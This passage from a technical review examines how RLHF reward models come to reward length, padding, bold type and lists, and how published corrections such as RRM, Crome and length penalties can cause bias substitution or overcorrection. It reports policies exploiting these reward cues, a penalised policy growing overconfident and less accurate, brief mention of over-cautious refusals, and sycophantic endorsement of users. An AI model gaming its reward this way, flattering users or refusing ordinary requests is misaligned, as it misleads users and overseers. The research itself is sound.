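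The separate comparisons also show how large a length penalty should be. In the table below, a hypothetical reward model adds 0.6 points for the ten extra words and another 0.6 for the step.

| Answer | Words | Score | After a penalty of 0.06 per word | After a penalty of 0.12 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13 | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.56 |
| Padded | 23 | 1.60 | 0.22 | −1.16 |
| With the boiling step | 23 | 2.20 | 0.82 | −0.56 |

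A penalty of 0.06 per word cancels the reward for padding and leaves the reward for the step. An analyst who had only the short answer and the one with the step might double the penalty to make the score independent of length, but then the reward model's scores would no longer account for the toxin.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) built both kinds of comparison from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding filler or restating a point. Others kept the length roughly constant and changed the content, for example by dropping details or replacing one fact with another. About 940,000 new pairs remained after a classifier checked the edits.

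The researchers first used the pairs with fixed content to diagnose a reward model. For 47% of the original pairs, changing only the length reversed the model's preference. This figure would be more informative alongside the reversal rate for rewording that keeps length the same, since a reward model with nearly random scores would reverse about half its preferences after any edit.

They then trained reward models on the new pairs and tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. An existing reward model matched 24.9% of these votes before retraining and 49.3% after. On RewardBench, the average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but accuracy on the chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Guessing would score 50% on both tests. Retraining removed the model's preference for long answers, but on these tests the retrained model could hardly tell good answers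 from bad ones.

Even so, a policy trained against the retrained model did better than one trained against the original. Its answers were about half as long, and an automatic judge preferred them to a fixed rival's in 32.6% of comparisons, compared with 28.5% for the other policy. The new reward may therefore contain useful information that the reward model tests missed. But the experiment is stronger evidence that training can remove a length preference than that it can teach a reward model to judge content instead.

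The edits are imperfect. Kim and colleagues count a change of format as a change of length with fixed content, and their example turns a plain paragraph about a singer's albums into a chatty bulleted list. They also assume that any preference between two answers of similar length reflects content, so they would count a preference for bullets as a judgement about content.

### What longer answers do for readers

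Preferences don't show whether people understand a longer answer better. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) looked at how students responded to an AI tutor. Each extra 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. Here again, added words and added information relate differently to the outcome, which in this case is comprehension. But the study didn't vary length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more to students who were already confused.

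*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of an answer and misunderstanding. Among hard-to-read answers in conversations about finance, longer ones were less likely to be misunderstood, perhaps because the extra text explained the difficult words.

People may also value text that they don't read. In one of the user studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants said they valued long, comprehensive answers, yet they tended to scan the longer ones for relevant information. The study had only 11 participants, but it suggests a plausible way for longer answers to win votes even when the extra text informs no one.

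*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers when judged accuracy is equal. But equally accurate answers can contain different amounts of information, so the other 91% may want more content rather than more words.

People seem to dislike padding when they can compare it directly. In the controlled edits by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version of an answer only about a third of the time, and voters in PRISM and Chatbot Arena tended to reject answers with redundant information. The preference for long answers in ordinary data therefore probably comes largely from what the longer answers contain. A reward model that rewards padding has then generalized wrongly from mostly sensible choices, which would explain why a reward model can rely on length much more than the raters do.

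### How little data it takes to teach a taste for bold type

A policy can add formatting even more easily than it can add words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure". In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold type. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers. The gap for bold was far larger in comparisons judged by GPT-4, where 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers contained it.

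These gaps reflect both the appeal of formatting and the ability of the models that use it. To separate the two, the researchers took answers with a given feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis about 87% of the time. Six of the seven models tested favoured bold. Preferences for emojis varied widely, with one reward model choosing them only 15% of the time and another model 97%.

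The researchers treat 50% as the correct result because the two versions have the same content. That is reasonable for a stray exclamation mark, but a list can make the same content easier to use. They also gave the edited pairs only to models, so their evidence about human taste is the correlation in the Arena votes, which supports a mild preference better than the "strong biases" the paper attributes to people.

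One experiment tested how a reward model acquires a bias toward lists or bold type. The researchers removed every pair containing the feature being tested from UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time, as expected without a bias. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had a list or bold type.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
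|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, which was enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. Policies trained against reward models with both biases used more bold type and lists, and the increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score.

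The experiment's design made the bias easy to learn. After the filtering, the data contained no pairs in which a list lost, and the added pairs differed only in format, so nothing else could explain their labels. In an ordinary dataset, pairs in which the formatted answer lost might weaken the effect. Even so, deleting most of the offending pairs may not fix a format bias, because a few hundred that slip through could restore it.

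How quickly a reward model learns to prefer lists doesn't show whether that preference is spurious. The model would learn just as quickly from 100 pairs in which readers had a good reason to prefer the list.

### When formatting helps

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed human votes from a French site that compares chatbots, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other kinds of formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 54%. Lists raised the odds by 6.6% and emojis by 3.5%. Without the adjustment for other formatting, the figure for lists was 16.8%, so much of their apparent appeal came from the bold type and headings that tend to accompany them.

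Average effects this small can hide large disagreements. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* found that emojis had little effect on average, although 46% of users disliked them. Users disagreed most about links, emojis and tables. A reward model that gives such a feature the same weight for everyone will be wrong for some users.

People's preference for structure looks much stronger in some experiments. In the edits by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which compared exaggerated structure with none, people chose the more structured version about nine times in ten. Two ordinary answers, though, often differ by only a heading or a few bullets. Raters in the Community Alignment data, where one model wrote every answer, also tended to choose lists over prose. But in the small test in *Judging the Judges*, two people comparing formatted and plain versions agreed barely more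 often than they would by chance.

Few studies have tested the separate question of whether formatting helps people understand chatbot answers. In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and they took nearly 25% less time when highlights linked each fact in the answer to its source in the question. The paper connects its results with research in which misleading citations led people to trust wrong answers, so highlighting may also make an unchecked answer look checked. Because these highlights linked facts to their sources, the result is little evidence about the effect of frequent bolding.

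*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of an AI system's recommendations on very small screens. Structured explanations and prose produced no significant difference in how well people felt they understood the system. Showing that structure makes no difference would take an equivalence test, and the result may not carry over to full-sized screens.

Some formatting has a purpose that is obvious without a study. Someone who asks for a table should get one. Python code depends on its indentation, so flattening a code block can break the program. Numbered steps help a cook who keeps looking away from the screen, and a table helps someone compare the prices of four phone plans. A reward model that ignored all formatting would miss these differences in usefulness.

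Formatting is decorative if readers could use the answer just as well without it. Examples include an emoji after every heading and a two-sentence reply split into bullets. This depends on the task, so a list can be useful in a recipe but decorative in a condolence letter. A researcher could test a doubtful case by giving readers both versions and measuring how quickly and accurately they find what they need, as well as asking which they prefer.

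The table lists a verdict for each component under the four standards of quality. Unrequested lists and headings that help organise the content have their own row because the evidence for them differs from the evidence for requested formatting.

| Component | Raters' choices | Informed choice | Factual correctness | Longer-term interest | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Usually a fault when people notice it | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious, and may hinder understanding | Moderate for choices; weak for understanding |
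| Added information | Quality signal, up to a point | Quality signal if relevant | Quality signal if true | Quality signal if the user needs it and reads it | Good for choices; weak for benefit to users |
| Requested format | Quality signal | Quality signal | Spurious, except where format changes meaning, as in code | Usually a quality signal | Strong in principle; few direct tests |
| Unrequested format that organises the content | Often a quality signal | Probably a quality signal | Spurious | Probably a quality signal for long or complex answers | Mixed for choices; weak for understanding |
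| Decorative format | Weak quality signal for bold; people disagree about emojis | Spurious, except for people who enjoy it | Spurious | Probably spurious | Moderate for choices, but mostly correlations |

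## Removing a feature from the reward and testing the trained model

Besides asking readers about features such as padding or bold type in finished answers, a developer can remove a feature from the reward and train a policy on the changed reward. If exclamation marks are spurious, a policy trained on a reward that gives them no credit should produce answers that are no worse by the chosen standard. If the answers get worse, the exclamation marks may have had some value.

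The researcher trains two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts and training settings. One trains on the original reward and the other on the reward with the feature removed. The researcher then measures the quality of both policies' answers. There are several ways to remove a feature from a reward, and each relies on an assumption about what is spurious.

### Ways to remove a feature

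RRM, the 2024 method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, adds training pairs in which one answer belongs to a different prompt and is always labelled the loser. If the prompt asks how long to boil an egg, "Seven minutes" beats a long, tidy list of tax deductions. Lists are about as common among the losers in these pairs as among the winners, so they don't help the reward model predict the label. RRM treats anything unrelated to the prompt as an artifact. That includes emojis and stock opening phrases, but also good grammar, which helps readers whatever they asked. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the results, a policy trained with RRM won 52.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 33.5%, and gave shorter answers, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

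Crome, a 2025 method by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, trains a reward model on controlled edits. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. If a rewrite makes an answer less accurate by changing seven minutes to forty, the reward model learns to prefer the original. Other pairs differ mainly in style and count as ties. Nobody has to name the spurious features, but the method treats any quality missing from the list as spurious. The comparison of written criteria with readers' votes suggested that, for short stories, such a list can miss a good deal of what people value.

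Post-hoc calibration corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length over many answers, then subtracts the curve's value from each answer's score. Suppose the curve is at 4 for 300-word answers and at 2 for 50-word answers. A 300-word answer that scored 5 now gets 1, and a 50-word answer that scored 3.5 now gets 1.5, so the short answer ranks higher. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so it carries the same risk of overcontrol as the style regressions on Arena votes.

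Fein and colleagues make their correction inside the reward model, which represents each answer as a long list of numbers $h$ before turning it into a score. They average these lists over wordy correct answers to maths questions, do the same for concise correct answers, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then subtract the part of each answer's list that lies along it:

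$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along that direction. The assumption is that the direction carries little besides wordiness, which seems roughly right, because removing it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for sycophancy. The researchers could not make the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without making them worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with right ones.

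*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, edits only the final weights that turn the list of numbers into a score. It starts with a set of named attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and for each new dataset reduces the influence of those that most affect the scores. It selects them without using data on which answers people preferred, so it cannot distinguish attributes that should influence the scores in that dataset from those that should not.

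The edits raised one reward model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1% on a test built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice. The initial score is so far below chance that it suggests style favored the wrong answer in most of the pairs. If so, almost any reduction in style's influence would raise the score. The tests on policies are more informative. In those tests, a separate language model judged the policies' answers to be less needlessly wordy and less sycophantic, at comparable quality.

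### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a removal by two measurements on the trained policies. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ the one trained on the corrected reward. With $R$ for true quality and $\phi_j$ for a spurious feature that the correction did not target, the measurements are

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

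| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

*Bias substitution* occurs when removing one misleading cue from the reward makes the policy exploit another. For example, a policy no longer rewarded for length might start to flatter users. *Overcorrection* occurs when the removal also reduces real quality, as when a policy stops including the steps someone needs to reset a router.

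The formal definition of "harmful substitution" is slightly broader than the name, because it counts a change in either direction. If a length correction also made a policy flatter less, and quality fell for some other reason, the result would still meet the definition.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Most benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish success from substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because a trained policy writes new answers, which depend on the model it started from.

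A simplified version of their proof goes as follows:

1. A reward model adds up three features of an answer: its length, its confidence and its accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone, so length and confidence are spurious.
2. A correction deletes length from the sum.
3. Four developers use the same reward model, the same correction and the same test set. Every test score is therefore identical for all four.
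4. Their starting models differ. In some, longer answers tend to be more accurate, and in others less.
5. Rewarding length makes answers longer, and also increases whatever tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers. Deleting length from the reward takes that side effect away.

If the features are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and $\beta = 1$, deleting length from the reward changes each of the other features by the negative of its correlation with length in the starting model.

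| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, length and the other spurious feature are positively correlated, so removing the reward for length also reduces the other feature. The table uses a negative correlation to show the more worrying case, in which confidence rises.

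Rankings also don't reflect the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling $\beta$. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so they also change how strongly the reward influences the policy.

For starting model D, training raises accuracy by 1.5 standard deviations with the original reward and by only 1.0 with the corrected reward. But the corrected policy has also moved only half as far from the starting model, by the measure used in the training penalty. If the developer trains harder until the distances match, accuracy rises by 1.41, nearly the original gain. Confidence also rises by 1.41, compared with 1.0 at the shorter distance.

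A second theorem establishes that measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in answers from both trained policies is enough to determine the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes, but it gives developers a usable checklist. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short training run from at least two unrelated starting models. They also recommend reporting changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.

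Such a test can rule out substitution only among the measured features. Measuring more features also produces more false alarms. The researchers accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

The impossibility result has a partial exception. If the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, an analyst can weight each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

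The theorem also concerns guarantees, so fixed tests can still be useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection, and 0.61 with the results of policy training. Benchmark accuracy is therefore well worth using to choose between reward models, but it is too weak a predictor to show that a particular correction did no harm.

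### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward came from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the liking for triple spaces, minus a penalty for length:

$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

They trained four policies at each of three penalties (0, 4 and 8) on prompts from UltraFeedback. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question, the policy generated a free-form answer and an estimate of how likely that answer was to be correct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability.

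| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

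The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the larger setting, the policies also became less accurate on trivia and more confident, and their confidence became a worse indicator of whether they were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so RLHF in general did not cause them.

The researchers class this as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new cue. They suggest that because hedging takes up words and reward models already tend to score it lower, a length penalty further discourages it. That is plausible, but the results support it only loosely. Stated confidence rose by four percentage points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and sounding more confident doesn't make a model lose its knowledge of trivia. The classification requires only that both changes occur, not that the new cue causes the loss. The researchers didn't test whether confidence had gained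 influence over the reward, or whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often.

The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. That penalty was severe, and a gentler one might have caused no loss. At a setting of 8, an extra 30 tokens lowered an answer's score by 2.4 points, and by the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 2.4 gives the higher-scoring answer a 92% chance of being preferred.

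Even so, a developer could easily have missed the harm in this run. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have reported a success.

Another experiment with the same kind of penalty found a different side effect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) saw the penalised policy's win rate decline late in training and attributed this to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often the penalised policy and an unpenalised one produced them.

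Flattery is another candidate, because flattering answers can be short. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit disputes in which other users had judged the poster at fault. After accounting for the model and the dispute, answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. In the training run, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often policies abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, which is a different kind of sycophancy.

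### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections, the calibration curve and the subtracted direction, on five reward models. They used a small language model to generate 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each reward model scored highest with and without the correction.

The calibration worked very well by its own measure, reducing the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and a pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts. For instance, a reward model might give higher scores to business plans, which are long, than to one-line facts. A curve fitted to pooled scores can therefore over- or under-correct for length among the answers to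 a single prompt.

The table shows the average correlation within prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare answers chosen with the correction to those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After subtraction | Win rate with calibration | Win rate with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
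| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, three reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The win rates fell significantly below 50% for two reward models under calibration and for one under subtraction. On school maths problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%, while subtraction lowered it only to 71.3%.

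The remaining correlation with length did not reliably show whether a correction had helped. Subtraction nearly eliminated the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B but produced the worst win rate in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's choices improved slightly with calibration, even though its remaining correlation was the largest in the table.

These comparisons deserve some caution. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the re-test and the subtraction method, which did better overall. They ran the calibration at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. Most of the win rates are close to 50%, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was told to make its answers. The re-test didn't measure confidence or flattery,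 so we can't tell whether the failures came from substitution or overcorrection.

The published literature has the same gap. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training.

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the necessary checks on other features are missing | 12 |
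| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

Two of the five failures come from the re-test, not the original papers. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's answers. RRM reported length, one of its targets, and Crome reported length and refusals. Using Crome's reward model instead of the uncorrected one raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

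The survey doesn't show that the other 25 corrections failed. Twelve of them improved the answers by some measure of quality, and many may work as well as they appear to.

### Removing a feature by degrees

When quality falls, the correction may have been too strong, or it may have removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues propose a test that helps tell these apart, which is to remove only part of the feature. If $g$ is the reward model's estimated reliance on feature $\phi$, the partly corrected reward is

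$$r_c = r - c\,g\,\phi,$$

where $c$ runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). The researcher trains a policy at several values of $c$, keeps every other setting the same, and plots the quality of the answers. The invented results below show two patterns, with quality measured as the win rate against a fixed rival.

| Share of the feature removed | Correction too strong | Correction removes real quality |
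|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 63% | 58% |
| 50% | 64% | 55% |
| 75% | 61% | 51% |
| 100% | 55% | 46% |

In the middle column, full removal makes the answers worse but partial removal improves them, so the developer should keep the correction but weaken it. In the last column, every step of removal makes the answers worse, which suggests that rewarding the feature was justified.

Partly removing a feature from the reward can improve the policy even if the feature isn't spurious, because the reward model may have given too much weight to something useful. In the kidney-bean example, a moderate length penalty cancelled the reward for padding, but doubling the penalty also cancelled the reward for the boiling step.

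Few such sweeps have been published. The length-penalty run is a crude example, with accuracy of 0.56, 0.52 and 0.41 at its three settings, but both of its penalties may have been too heavy to show whether a lighter one would help.

Fein and colleagues varied the strength of a correction for confidence, though they tested reward models rather than trained policies. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A good reward model should score "high" highest mostly on questions where it can identify the right answer. The table shows the correlation between scoring "high" highest and identifying the right answer.

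| Reward model | No removal | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing confidence from the reward more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For the two Llama-based models, removing it at half strength was harmless or helpful, but removing it fully destroyed most of the useful information. Confidence seems to have been partly a misleading cue and partly a real sign of what the reward model had learned, in proportions that varied by model.

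### What the result says about the feature

Removing a feature from the reward can make the policy worse even if the feature contributes nothing to quality. With starting model D, length is spurious by construction, yet removing it from the reward lowers accuracy because longer answers from that model happened to be more accurate. Partial removal doesn't reveal that length is spurious, since the gain in accuracy falls steadily from 1.5 to 1.0 as more of the reward for length is removed. The prediction that a policy trained without a spurious feature will be no worse is therefore only a rule of thumb, and it can fail when the feature accompanies quality in the starting model's answers.

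A different starting model can reverse the result, so it's better to use at least two. The choice of starting model can also hide an effect. If a model almost never uses emojis, and training doesn't teach it to, removing emojis from the reward will change nothing, whether or not readers like them.

The result also depends on the data used to fit the correction. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward depended on both a feature and its square. Changing only the feature's average value in the fitting data changed the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

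The measure of quality has to be independent of the reward. Suppose a developer removes the reward for padding, then compares the old and new policies using a language model that rates padded answers higher. The new policy will probably lose, and padding will look like a sign of quality. Human judges who mistake length for effort would cause the same problem, unless quality is defined by their choices. Factual tests avoid this problem but cover fewer aspects of quality, and the length-penalty run shows that even two tests of knowledge can give conflicting results about whether a policy got worse.

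A further training run could help separate substitution from a real loss. For the length-penalty experiment, this run would keep the penalty and also remove the reward for sounding confident. If trivia accuracy recovered, that would be good evidence that the shift towards confidence had caused the drop. If accuracy stayed low while confidence returned to normal, the more likely cause would be the penalty itself or another, unmeasured cue.

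## Annotation methods that reduce reliance on surface cues

Correcting a reward after training can remove credit for quality along with credit for a misleading cue, so it would be better to collect labels that depend less on such cues. Developers can change the pairs that raters see, the question they answer, the help they get, or what happens to their labels afterwards.

The evidence that these changes work is mostly indirect. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters of chatbot answers to different instructions or interfaces and measured how much their choices depended on length, tone or formatting. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which found that training people and changing the interface both altered the preferences they expressed. But its aim was to make people's choices fit the mathematical assumptions of RLHF,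 not to make them ignore a surface cue. Most other studies measure something related, such as whether raters spot factual errors or agree with one another.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots. It treats preferences for style and length as tendencies of human judgement that are difficult to eliminate during collection, and leaves them to later analysis. That is reasonable for a site whose visitors write their own prompts and may not read both answers, but a developer who pays raters has more control over collection.

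### Changing the pairs

If both answers in a pair have the same length and formatting, a rater can't use those features to choose between them. A developer can select pairs that already match, or have a language model rewrite both answers in one style. The clearest measured effect on human choices comes from the study by Hu and colleagues described earlier, in which matching answer lengths to within about 200 words roughly halved the penalty for concise answers.

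Another option is to hide the cue from annotators. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) masked words associated with a style before asking people how similar two texts were in content. If raters had instead been told to ignore such words, they might have disagreed about which ones to ignore. Stripping the formatting from both answers also hides a cue and takes almost no effort, but length can't be masked.

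The main objection to matched pairs is that their answers are unlike real ones. Rewriting can change how certain an answer sounds, and raters judge prose that no user will see. Matched pairs also can't teach a reward model to ignore formatting, because they never include a well-formatted answer that loses to a better plain one. Without such examples, about 100 biased pairs can give a reward model a clear preference for formatting, as the experiment with lists showed. It therefore makes sense to mix matched pairs with ordinary ones and to test the reward model on ordinary answers.

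Varying the style at random solves the training problem and also measures the cue's effect. Suppose each pair contains one correct answer and one with an error. In ordinary data, a strong model may write most of the correct answers and also like bullet points. If its answers win 80% of the time, we can't tell how much the bullets contributed. Now suppose the developer tosses a coin for each pair to decide which answer gets bullets, with these results:

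| Answer with bullets | How often the correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 80% |
| The one with the error | 60% |

Because a coin placed the bullets, the pairs in the two rows are otherwise alike on average, so the 20-point difference comes from the bullets. Let $q$ be what correctness adds to an answer's score and $b$ what bullets add. By the Bradley–Terry formula,

$$q + b = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad q - b = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41,$$

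so $q$ is about 0.90 and $b$ about 0.49. In the ordinary data, a reward model could have credited the whole 1.39 to bullets. In the randomised data it can't, because answers with bullets win only 60% of the time.

Raters still like bullets after randomisation, so a reward model trained on these labels will learn to reward them a little. But the developer now knows the size of the effect and can subtract it, or keep it if bullets make the answers more useful.

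The same design could test any annotation method. Suppose half the raters get a new interface. If their $b$ is 0.2 and their $q$ is still 0.90, the interface has made them rely less on bullets without making them less sensitive to errors.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) applies this logic to length. When a judge compares a wordy and a terse version of the same content, the quality of the content cancels out and the effect of length remains. The paper also tests corrections on pairs with known right answers. On two sets where length and formatting misled the judge, correcting for them raised its agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86% and from 63% to 80%. On a set where length was a fair guide to the right answer, agreement barely changed. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and there seems to be no comparable trial with human raters.

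*The Decision to Verify* (2026) varied the tone of chatbot answers shown to people. For each question, the researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a neutral version and a warm version with emojis. They avoided generating the warm versions independently so that only the style would differ. The study examined when people rely on a chatbot's answer, not which of two answers they prefer.

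*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) formally distinguishes randomising an instruction from randomising a feature. A model told to use bullets may also explain less, and the raters' response would then reflect both changes. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) gave each message a length budget to keep style instructions from changing its length. This reduced the differences in length but, as the paper acknowledges, did not rule out all confounding from length. Formatting is easier to randomise because a simple program can add or remove bold type without changing the words.

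### Changing the question

The easiest change is to tell raters what to ignore. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gave raters the raw text of each answer, with asterisks in place of bold type, and told them that such markers "should not influence your assessment". It is unclear whether raters can follow such an instruction.

Instructions and training may affect labels in other ways too. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters hired through one company usually called the answer they preferred "better", while those hired through another often called it only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its raters to give stronger judgements, but the two groups also worked on different prompts.

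Separate ratings for content and style let a rater record that an answer is pleasant to read without counting this towards its accuracy. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters agreed more on which answer had the better content than on which better matched a given writer's style. But raters can agree about content because they were all swayed by the same style.

The usual objection to separate ratings is that people's judgment of one attribute affects how they rate the others. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported extra factual errors in answers that were merely off topic. In PRISM, people rated their chosen answers on seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity. Chen and colleagues found that the 21 models' average scores on these attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92. Some of this is because good models tend to be good at most things.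 But people also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names had almost no association with that rating.

The leakage is only partial. After adjusting for each model's overall perceived quality, Chen and colleagues still found that people who cared more about an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. Having different people rate different attributes also helps, because a person's rating of style can't then affect their rating of accuracy. But it doesn't help if a confident tone influences everyone who rates accuracy, and it multiplies the cost because several people must read each answer.

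**Marking the text.** In 2023, Wu and colleagues had raters mark specific faults in an answer, such as false or irrelevant passages, and trained separate reward models for different kinds of fault. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has raters highlight what they like and dislike, explain why, and only then choose the better answer. Having to point to good passages makes it harder for raters to reward an answer just for being long.

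However, raters can mark only the errors they notice, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. Raters in the highlighting study were also told to use the tie option "very, very rarely". When two answers are about equally good, raters who must choose one have little to go on except surface features, so allowing ties may be a simple way to keep those features out of the labels.

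**Written reasons.** HelpSteer3's raters scored each answer on five qualities, justified its helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words without mentioning the other answer, and then briefly explained their preference. *RLBFF* (2025) turns written feedback from the HelpSteer3 project into yes-or-no principles, each supported by a passage in the feedback. A reward model trained on these principles learns to judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, which gives it less opportunity to reward length as a proxy for general quality.

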